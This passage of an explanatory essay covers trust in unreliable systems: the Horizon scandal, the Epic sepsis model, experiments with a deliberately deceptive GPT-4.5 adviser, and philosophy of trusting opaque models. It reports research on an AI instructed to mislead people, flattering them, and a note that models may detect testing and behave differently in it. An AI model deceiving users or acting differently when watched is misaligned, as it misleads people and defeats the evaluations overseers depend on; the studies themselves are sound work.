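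Changes to the court rules have been slow and narrow in scope. *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee was concerned about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working. Its drafts aimed to encourage compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, not to remove the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on June 29, did not change the hearsay rules. Kidron's question in the March debate about how someone can contest a system's output "without having proper access to the system" therefore remains unanswered.

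### How the subpostmasters broke the loop

In 2009, Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and other subpostmasters recognized their own experiences in them. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in north Wales after refusing to accept its shortfalls, helped found a campaign group that year. A single complaint about Horizon could easily come from a dishonest manager, but dishonesty is a much less likely explanation for hundreds of similar complaints from people who had never met.

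The Post Office also had a chance to correct itself. In 2013 one of its own barristers advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The people his evidence had helped convict could have used this advice, but they did not see it until 2020.

Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office together, which let them pay for lawyers and a computer expert that Castleton could not afford alone. The court ordered disclosure of Fujitsu's records, including thousands of entries from its log of known errors. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), issued that December, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat.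 The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), from the Post Office's files, concedes that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point", except that the judge considered the version of Horizon then in use "relatively robust".

The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's and Hamilton's. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024, a few months after a television drama brought the story to a wide audience. Computer Weekly notes that the drama revealed nothing new. Courts had known for four years that Horizon's evidence was unsafe, but most of those convicted had not appealed.

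The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard from 298 witnesses over 226 days. Its first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but had maintained that it was accurate. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, at least 59 contemplated suicide, and there was a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves as a result. According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have received more than £1.2 billion in redress. Some people waited decades to be cleared. The husband of a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998 told Beamish that the letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026.

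### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic sepsis model, which was in use for years before anyone published a large independent test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. The model came from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records. It repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from those records and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

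Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only the scores calculated before sepsis began. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows:

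| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It also produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it correctly identified. It identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

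Doctors on a ward would have had trouble noticing this. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears. The doctors either recognize the sepsis themselves or find it later, and nothing on the screen shows that the model missed it. False alarms are much more visible, but a doctor may reasonably accept them in order to catch the real cases.

Part of the gap between the two AUCs seems to come from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then doctors have often ordered tests and drugs, and the news outlet STAT reported that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A model that uses such orders can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Its apparent accuracy could therefore be partly circular, like that of Anna's chatbot, which seemed accurate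 because she had learned her answers from it.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, supports this explanation. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

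Epic objected that the 2021 study had tested the model without first adjusting it to the hospital, which customers were supposed to do, and that customers could see the formula and its inputs. The first objection is partly valid for the share of missed cases, because a lower threshold would have caught more of them, though with more false alarms. It is weaker for the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Both studies come from a single hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

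Epic released a revised version of the model in 2022, so the Michigan figures describe the earlier one. STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2025 a federal rule began requiring suppliers of certified health-record software to tell customers how their predictive tools had been developed and tested, but the government proposed dropping this requirement at the end of that year.

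### Who held the missing evidence

It was possible to understand both systems. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Fujitsu's engineers could trace many of its faults. The sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula. Subpostmasters, however, lacked the transaction records and the error log, and did not know that others had the same trouble. Hospitals had no independent measurement of how well the model worked on their patients.

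The more important difference is who could check the computer's output. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare Horizon's figures with the underlying records, and both had reasons not to publish what they found. A hospital could compare the sepsis model's scores with what later happened to its patients, and unlike the Post Office, it had no prosecutions to defend. The Michigan researchers did not need a court order, though they did need time, expertise and permission to use patient records.

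This probably explains much of the difference in how long the errors lasted. Twenty years passed between Horizon's introduction and the High Court's judgment, while Epic revised its model a little over a year after the Michigan study appeared. But access to records did not automatically lead to correction. Hundreds of hospitals had the records they needed for a similar test, and each could assume that Epic or another hospital had already done it.

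## Do people notice when an AI adviser keeps being wrong?

Subpostmasters and hospital doctors lacked the evidence that could have exposed their systems' errors. We cannot tell from their cases how much that evidence would have changed their trust, because we cannot observe, for example, how subpostmasters would have reacted if Horizon's fault logs had been open to everyone. An experiment can approximate that comparison by giving two groups the same inaccurate adviser and showing only one group the correct answers.

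Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people keep relying on a chatbot that is always wrong. Participants who saw the correct answers came to rely on it less, though many still followed its advice. Participants who never saw the correct answers relied on it about as much as on a chatbot that was always right.

### How the experiments worked

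Each participant first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. In one question, a person in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, and participants had to say whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a preliminary test with 90 students, 19% got this right, and the students averaged 47% on the whole set, slightly worse than guessing.

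The participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. The first four conversations covered questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people adopted its answer.

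In the first experiment, all 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and in the second, none of the 128 did. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. Its last question was harder for the adviser, because the participant had already answered it correctly with about 95% confidence. About half of these students had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line hint.

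Among those who had conversations, the following shares adopted the adviser's answer to the last question:

| Adviser's record so far | Unsure, answers shown | Unsure, answers not shown | Sure and right, answers shown | Sure and right, answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

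When people didn't see the correct answers, the adviser's record made no clear difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser did ten points better than the always-right one, but with about 50 people in each group, that could easily be chance. Groups of this size are also too small to rule out a slight advantage for the always-right adviser, though one as large as the 46 points found among people who saw the answers is very unlikely.

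Seeing the correct answers did not fully stop people from following a bad adviser. In the first experiment, 61% of students who had just watched the adviser get four questions wrong still sided with it on the fifth. The researchers estimated the share who would have switched anyway, because they were unsure, at only about 40%. When participants were nearly certain of their own answer and had seen four errors, 21% sided with the adviser, which was not significantly more than chance.

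A good record also misled people. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the last question, and 67% of those who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer to follow its advice. They had a fair reason to listen when it disagreed with them, because two of those four successes had corrected mistakes they had made with confidence.

### Trust without a record

Most people gave in to the adviser from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to begin cautiously and trust it more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, where students saw the answers, they gave in to the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the half-right adviser, the rate fell from 77% to 54%. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the answers, the rate did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

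They conclude that trust in chatbots is "lost rather than gained". That seems slightly too strong, because in the third experiment seeing the answers raised the always-right adviser's success from 38% to 67%. People who start out sure that an adviser is wrong apparently give it credit once they see that its answers are right. But the experiments do support the claim that people trusted the adviser before it had any record, and trusted it less only when they saw evidence of error.

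The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them saw the correct answers. Of those making the decisions, 140 consulted GPT-5 and 123 consulted another participant, without being told whether the adviser was an AI or a human. They ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human, including those that began in agreement. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, they ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time with the AI and 50% of the time with a human.

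A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%.

These human advisers, however, were ordinary participants rather than experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and in about half the cases they had originally chosen the other one. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One explained a correct answer by claiming that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". People may have had good reason to distrust such advisers even when their answers were right. The experiment shows that people trust a chatbot more than an uninformed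 stranger, but leaves open whether they would trust it more than a doctor.

### Noticing errors without blaming the adviser

People who never saw the correct answers evidently still noticed some of the adviser's errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser won 83% of disagreements, while the always-wrong adviser won 53%. By the last question, however, the two advisers were equally persuasive.

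Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, they rejected each wrong answer without losing trust in the adviser. Anna might likewise reject her chatbot's advice to eat six eggs a day and then ask it about her blood pressure.

People who formed a lower opinion of the adviser did not always act on it. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, although most had just followed its advice on the last question. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways feedback can fail. It may not change people's reported beliefs about a system, it may change their beliefs too little, or it may change their beliefs without changing how much they rely on the system. These failures need different remedies, since more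 proof that the adviser is poor will do little for someone who already believes it.

Participants also had trouble telling why the adviser was wrong. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser almost as likely to have made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). The distinction matters because an honest adviser that is bad at physics may still be good at history, while one that is trying to mislead is unsafe on any subject.

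People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade on questions about those subjects, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade in general. The adviser was more likely to persuade people when its first message included flattery, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so they cannot say whether it was the cause.

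### How far the results reach

Everyone in the fourth experiment saw the answers, so the finding about people who never saw them comes only from students at one American university. Participants earned nothing for being right. They had five short conversations in one session, averaging a little over a minute each in the first experiment. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may have learned things about it that people can't learn in five conversations.

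The researchers also chose difficult questions and told participants not to look anything up. Someone at home could search for the canoe problem and find the answer in a minute. But feedback at home is rarely as clear as it was in the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of dietary or financial advice may arrive late and have many possible causes, and that some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

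Finally, a chatbot that is always wrong is an artificial case. The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to deceive people on questions it could have answered correctly, and a model that errs by accident may argue differently. The case is still useful as an extreme test. If people cannot tell an always-wrong adviser from a perfect one without seeing the answers, they are unlikely to tell an adviser that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time.

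### When people can judge an adviser for themselves

Other experiments have found that people can sometimes identify a bad adviser without learning the correct answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. After each judgment, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

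Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, and the tone made no significant difference to how well they told the advisers apart. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the group without the tone had only 23 people, and its preference for the more accurate advisers narrowly missed statistical significance on its own (p = .07).

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that when people don't know the correct answer, they use their own confidence to judge an adviser. Someone who is sure of an answer can be equally sure that an adviser who disagrees is wrong, and can trust that adviser less next time. Disagreement should reduce trust less when the person is unsure of their own answer.

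Their formula for agreement helps to explain why this method failed with the chatbots. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The dot task was calibrated so that people would be right about 71% of the time. They should therefore have agreed with an adviser who was right 80% of the time on about 62% of judgments, and with one who was right 60% of the time on about 54%. That gap is small, but each adviser gave an opinion a hundred times, and participants could give extra weight to the judgments they felt sure about.

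If *a* is 50%, the formula gives 50% whatever *b* is. Someone who is right half the time will agree equally often with a perfect adviser and a hopeless one. Jones and colleagues created this situation in their experiments. Participants had been wrong on exactly two of the first four questions, and every adviser agreed with them on exactly two. Confidence could not help either, because the researchers had selected confident mistakes as well as confident correct answers. Participants could judge the adviser only by the quality of its arguments.

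This makes the participants' failure easier to excuse and limits what the experiments show. People who know a subject fairly well and consult an adviser many times should be able to learn something from how often it agrees with them. But people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the subject. Their confidence may also be a poor sign that they are right, at least on tricky questions. Across the four experiments, participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

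The form of the advice also affects how easily people notice errors. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger had people guess the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't know when the United States adopted its constitution can still tell that 1450 is absurd. An adviser who chooses between "up" and "down" cannot make such an obvious mistake, and a chatbot can give plausible reasons for its choice.

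Pescetelli and Yeung warn that if an adviser and the person judging it tend to make the same mistakes, agreement makes the adviser look better than it is. In later experiments, they created such overlap and found that it distorted trust. The warning applies directly to Anna, who learned many of her beliefs from her chatbot.

### Errors in the reasoning

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its answers, and a careful reader might find a flaw in them without knowing the correct answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested how often people find such flaws. They showed each of 800 people a picture and short description of a single social situation, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. In some cases the reasoning was sound, and in others the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a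 contradiction or added an invented detail.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. They reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail and 39% with a missing step, but also in about 15% of cases with no error. If readers who miss an error still report one 15% of the time, only about 28% noticed the missing step.

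People who missed an error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 given by people who had read sound reasoning. Those who caught an error rated theirs at 1.99. This doesn't prove that catching the error lowered their trust, because the researchers could not control who caught it. People who already disliked the verdict may have searched harder for mistakes, and participants who agreed more with the verdict did tend to report fewer errors.

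The researchers did randomize the tone of the reasoning. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the share of participants reporting an error to about 41%, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording. A confident tone therefore made people less likely to notice errors, although it barely changed their trust in the system.

Missing steps may be the most important of these errors in practice because they are common and hard to notice. They were the most frequent fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without tampering. Some are harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions, which a reader can find by comparing two sentences, because the reader needs some idea of what should be there.

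Participants in this experiment had an advantage because they were asked directly whether there was an error. Ordinary users get no such prompt, and they may be tired. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

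### Who checks the evidence?

People can also compare an AI's answer with the documents behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, with its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong on half of them. Two thirds of the participants also saw a written explanation. All participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

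Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less (r = −.29). The relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in use of evidence. Trust may reinforce itself by making people check less, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the researchers measured trust after the task, and the evidence would have revealed that many of the verdicts were wrong, so some people may have trusted the system less because they had checked it.

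The overall results are more encouraging than this correlation. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and still accepted it 36% of the time when it was wrong. They distinguished good advice from bad far better than the students who had only a chatbot's arguments.

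Convenience probably explains part of this. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies that put the evidence behind links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Their own participants could read the evidence without leaving the page and were paid to check claims. Even so, the explanations seem to have replaced some checking. Among people who saw only a verdict and a percentage, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also received explanations.

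### Why people also abandon good algorithms

An older line of research seems to contradict this, because it found that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

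In all five studies the model was more accurate than the human forecasters, but people who had watched it make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to people losing confidence more quickly in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake.

The two sets of results are consistent given what participants could see. Everyone who watched the statistical model also saw how the students had done. The model predicted each student's exact percentile rank, so it nearly always missed by some amount, and participants could see these errors. By contrast, a chatbot's wrong answer about the canoe looks just like a correct one until somebody provides the solution.

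In the fourth chatbot experiment, everyone saw the solutions. The share of people the AI persuaded was 35 percentage points lower when it had been right half the time than when it had always been right. For human advisers, the gap was six points and not statistically significant. People therefore appear to judge machines more harshly than humans for visible errors, a pattern similar to algorithm aversion. But they initially trusted the chatbot so much that, even when it had been right only half the time, it was no less persuasive than the human advisers.

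People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and accept a machine's output without checking it. The same person can do both. Anna may follow her chatbot for a year because she sees none of its errors, then give it up after one embarrassing mistake, even if it is still better than her alternatives. She learns from a visible error that the chatbot is imperfect, but she also needs to know how often it errs and how often her alternatives do.

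Even people who regularly see a system's errors judge its accuracy poorly when they rely on impressions instead of counting. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a system that located objects in photographs. Those who corrected its errors by hand thought it was less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought it was getting worse over time, although its accuracy hadn't changed. In similar experiments with a system that sorted texts by topic, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, participants thought the system was getting better, although its accuracy hadn't changed either.

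## What does a good record show about an AI system whose workings are hidden?

People who count a system's errors will judge it better than people who go by impressions, but a count covers only the cases that somebody has checked, and users want to know about the next case. Someone who understands how the system works can often tell whether that case resembles the ones it has already handled, while users of an opaque system have to assume that it does.

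Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone cannot justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Deep learning is the method behind chatbots and most other current AI. A training program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, sometimes billions of them, until the model's outputs closely match a large set of examples. Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, and that opacity does not matter when they can verify the outputs independently. He objects only to "brute inductive considerations", meaning the inference that a model is reliable just because it has been right so far.

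### Why past success is not enough

Duede sets aside the record of deep learning as a whole, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable model have failed, and those failures would not count against a particular model that succeeded. Scientists therefore look at the record of the model they want to use. They usually hold back a random part of their data during training and then score the model on it. A high score shows that the model has not merely memorized its training examples.

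However, the test data come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a hospital trains two models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its staff scan the sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. One model learns to recognize pneumonia in the lungs, and the other learns to recognize the mark. Both score 95% on the scans that the hospital set aside, because the sickest patients' scans have the mark there too. At a hospital whose machines print no mark, only the first model would still work.

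Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data do not determine which of many equally good-looking models the training will produce. Duede cites 2020 work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who found that such models can behave very differently in use. If half the models that score 95% rely on the mark, a buyer who knows only the score has an even chance of getting one that does, however many scans from the same hospital went into the test.

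Opacity makes it hard to discard the bad model. If the hospital had used a simple formula with a dozen named inputs, an engineer could have seen that the mark counted for too much. People with access to a deep learning model can look at its weights, but they generally cannot tell from them what rule the model follows.

Finally, Duede argues that unusual cases come up fairly often in many domains. Many real quantities have "fat tails", which means that extreme events are much more likely than in a bell curve, where a user can almost ignore them. There are also more kinds of extreme events than any test set can include, so a model may handle every unusual case in its test and still fail on the next one.

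### What a thousand correct answers rule out

Statistics can show how much a clean record is worth under ideal conditions. Suppose Anna's chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without an error. If its true failure rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence:

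*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If a chatbot passes all of 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A chatbot that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 errors a day.

| Tests without an error | Highest failure rate left open | Errors a day at a million uses |
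|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A run of 1,000 tests without an error does not show that errors are extremely rare. The true error rate may be much lower than the 0.3% bound, or even zero. Even a rate of 0.3% may be better than the alternatives, since human advisers also make mistakes.

The bound also holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions people really ask. Suppose the test left out a kind of question that makes up 2% of real use. The clean record is then no evidence about those questions, and if the chatbot gets them all wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, or 23,000 errors a day. Models also often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so a test record may not describe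 their behavior in ordinary use.

If the sample is random, rare cases do not invalidate the bound, because they will appear in the test about as often as in use. Duede's argument needs some care here, because fat tails make it hard to estimate how much a model's failures will cost, but a tester can still estimate how often it fails. If one answer in 10,000 does $1 million of harm, the average cost is $100 an answer, yet a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of including no such case.

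An overall failure rate may also be of little use to an unusual person. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a kidney disorder that makes potassium dangerous, and the chatbot recommends a potassium-based salt substitute to every user with the disorder. Its overall failure rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. A user with the disorder needs to know how the chatbot does with people like her, but the 1,000 questions probably included none about her disorder. Even if 20 had been about it and the chatbot had answered them all correctly, its failure rate for users like her could still be as high as 14%.

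The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the model because of its score on this test, an assumption developers can easily violate. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that each fail on 0.5% of questions. Each has about a 0.7% chance of answering 1,000 questions without an error, but there is a 49% chance that at least one will. If the developer publishes only that model's score, customers will think its failure rate is below 0.3% when it is 0.5%. Testing the chosen model again on new questions would solve this.

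### Right once or right every time

A single score can also hide how consistently a model performs. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, calls a system capable if it can do a task, and reliable if people can expect it to do the task at all times and under a variety of conditions.

Suppose two models each answer 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try. The first always fails the same 3%, while the second errs at random and may fail any question on a given try. Testers who ask every question once will give the two models the same score.

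If the testers instead ask every question five times and require five correct answers, the first model will still score 97%, but the second will score only about 86% (0.97⁵) because it sometimes answers the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on another.

The single-try rate is still the right figure for someone who asks each question once. The lower figure matters to someone who gets one right answer from a chatbot and trusts it with that question from then on. It matters even more to a company whose software asks a model similar questions thousands of times a day.

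Errors can also cluster in one kind of question. Suppose a tenth of the questions involve pictures, and a model gets 21% of those wrong but only 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3%, and someone who saw only that figure would not know to be more careful with pictures.

A record also leaves out whatever nobody chose to count. Wood imagines a weapons system that reliably finds and strikes enemy vehicles but ignores whether civilians are nearby. Its hit rate would be excellent but would not show this disregard for civilians, which is the most important thing about the system.

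### Why a model is not like a thermometer

Scientists trust many tools that they do not fully understand. Duede argues that they cannot trust a deep learning model in the same way, because their reasons for trusting those tools go beyond past success.

Some instruments, such as the Geiger counter, depend on a physical process. Radiation passing through the counter's gas knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the resulting avalanche produces a charge the device can measure. At a high enough voltage, this has to happen every time. Users do not need to understand the process. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes when nobody could adequately explain how lenses bend light.

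Other instruments follow a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation, for example, can take many small steps to approximate the solution to equations that can't be solved exactly. Nobody can check all the steps, which is why Humphreys called simulations opaque, but mathematicians know why the method works and under what conditions. In principle, a person with enough time could do the whole calculation by hand.

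In Duede's view, a deep learning model fits neither description. Physics links a patient's lungs to the X-ray image, but the model gets from the image to the diagnosis using a mathematical function it learned from examples. A computer can carry out this function perfectly, yet nobody knows what principles the function embodies or when they apply. Researchers have tried to recover these principles, but Duede notes that the techniques available in 2022 explained at most how a model responds to particular inputs.

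The contrast with physical instruments may be less sharp than he suggests. After training, a model's weights are fixed, and the same input leads to the same calculation, apart from any randomness its designers add. In this respect the model is as regular as mercury. But mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer accurate at 10 and 30 degrees will be accurate at 20. A model may be right about two X-rays and wrong about a third that looks to a radiologist like something in between. A few tests of a model therefore don't justify confidence in many untested cases, as they would for a thermometer.

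### Why a model is not like a colleague

Scientists also accept each other's claims without checking them. In Duede's example, a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede calls these facts higher-order reasons. They show that good first-order reasons exist, in this case the proof. As Hardwig argued, the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

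Duede argues that even if a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, its opacity prevents anyone from evaluating them, so the model's reputation has no basis. Researchers can use a saliency map to estimate which parts of an image most affected the output, and then infer what the model was responding to. Scientists evaluate a colleague's claim more directly, by reading the colleague's argument.

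This part of Duede's case applies less well to chatbots that give reasons for their answers, which came into wide use after he wrote. A chatbot can write out a proof, and a mathematician can check it line by line. The proof is a first-order reason for the theorem whether or not it reflects the computation that produced it. Similarly, if Anna's chatbot cites a clinical trial, her cousin can read the trial. His argument still applies to models that give only a score or a forecast, and to explanations that no reader can check.

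### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that users can be justified in believing the results of a process without having insight into it. They adapt Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism, the theory that Vogel's fuel gauge case challenged. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

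Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms in general. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. People establish this reliability through "reliability indicators", which lie outside the algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three kinds that Durán recognizes:

- Technical robustness covers how well engineers designed, built and maintain the system.
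- Scientific practice covers whether the system implements accepted theories, or whether experts have assessed it against established knowledge.
- The social construction of reliability covers how different communities come to accept the system and its results.

Indicators like these can provide evidence that a score alone does not. Suppose the hospital learns that a model's developers trained it on scans from forty hospitals with different machines. The hospital would then have good reason to doubt that the model relies on one hospital's mark, even though nobody has read the model's weights. Computational reliabilism therefore seems right that a user can go beyond brute induction without making the model transparent.

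Defining a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time is too weak for many purposes. At the Michigan hospitals that tested the Epic sepsis model, few patients developed sepsis, so a program that never gave an alert would have been correct for 93% of stays. That program would count as reliable under this definition, even though it would be worthless for detecting sepsis.

As with Alston's crystal ball, the theory also does not establish whether Anna's chatbot is reliable. She has to go by the indicators, which vary in quality. Widespread acceptance is weak evidence when each community accepts a system because the others do, as English courts did with Horizon. Good engineering is better evidence, but only because people have found that well-engineered systems tend to give correct results, a finding that required independent checks.

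### AlphaFold2 and the people who tested it

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises a different problem. Koskinen agrees with the many philosophers who follow Hardwig in thinking that modern science depends on trust, but stresses that trust in this sense is more than the reliance we place on a ladder, because a trusted colleague can betray us and not just disappoint us. On this view, only agents who can take responsibility for their actions are proper objects of trust.

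On this view, a biologist may use a microscope that she doesn't understand as long as somebody does understand it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. Koskinen argues that no one can fill this role for an AI system too fast and complex for any human to grasp, so scientists can only rely on such a system, and must do so blindly.

She considers several solutions. Philosophers could adopt a less demanding notion of trust that covers machines, treat AI systems as something like agents, or treat a scientist and an AI system together as one extended agent for which the scientist takes responsibility. She thinks each of these conflicts with the usual account of how trust works in science.

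In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) offers the counterexample of AlphaFold2, a deep learning model from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody fully understands how it arrives at a prediction. Ortmann argues that scientists can still depend on it in a given context if trustworthy researchers have properly carried out empirical tests that convincingly establish its reliability there.

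Protein science is unusually well suited to such tests. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape without AlphaFold2, for instance by passing X-rays through crystals of the protein. In 2020 its developers entered it in CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The developers could not have trained the model on the unpublished answers, and the judges would have seen any wrong prediction.

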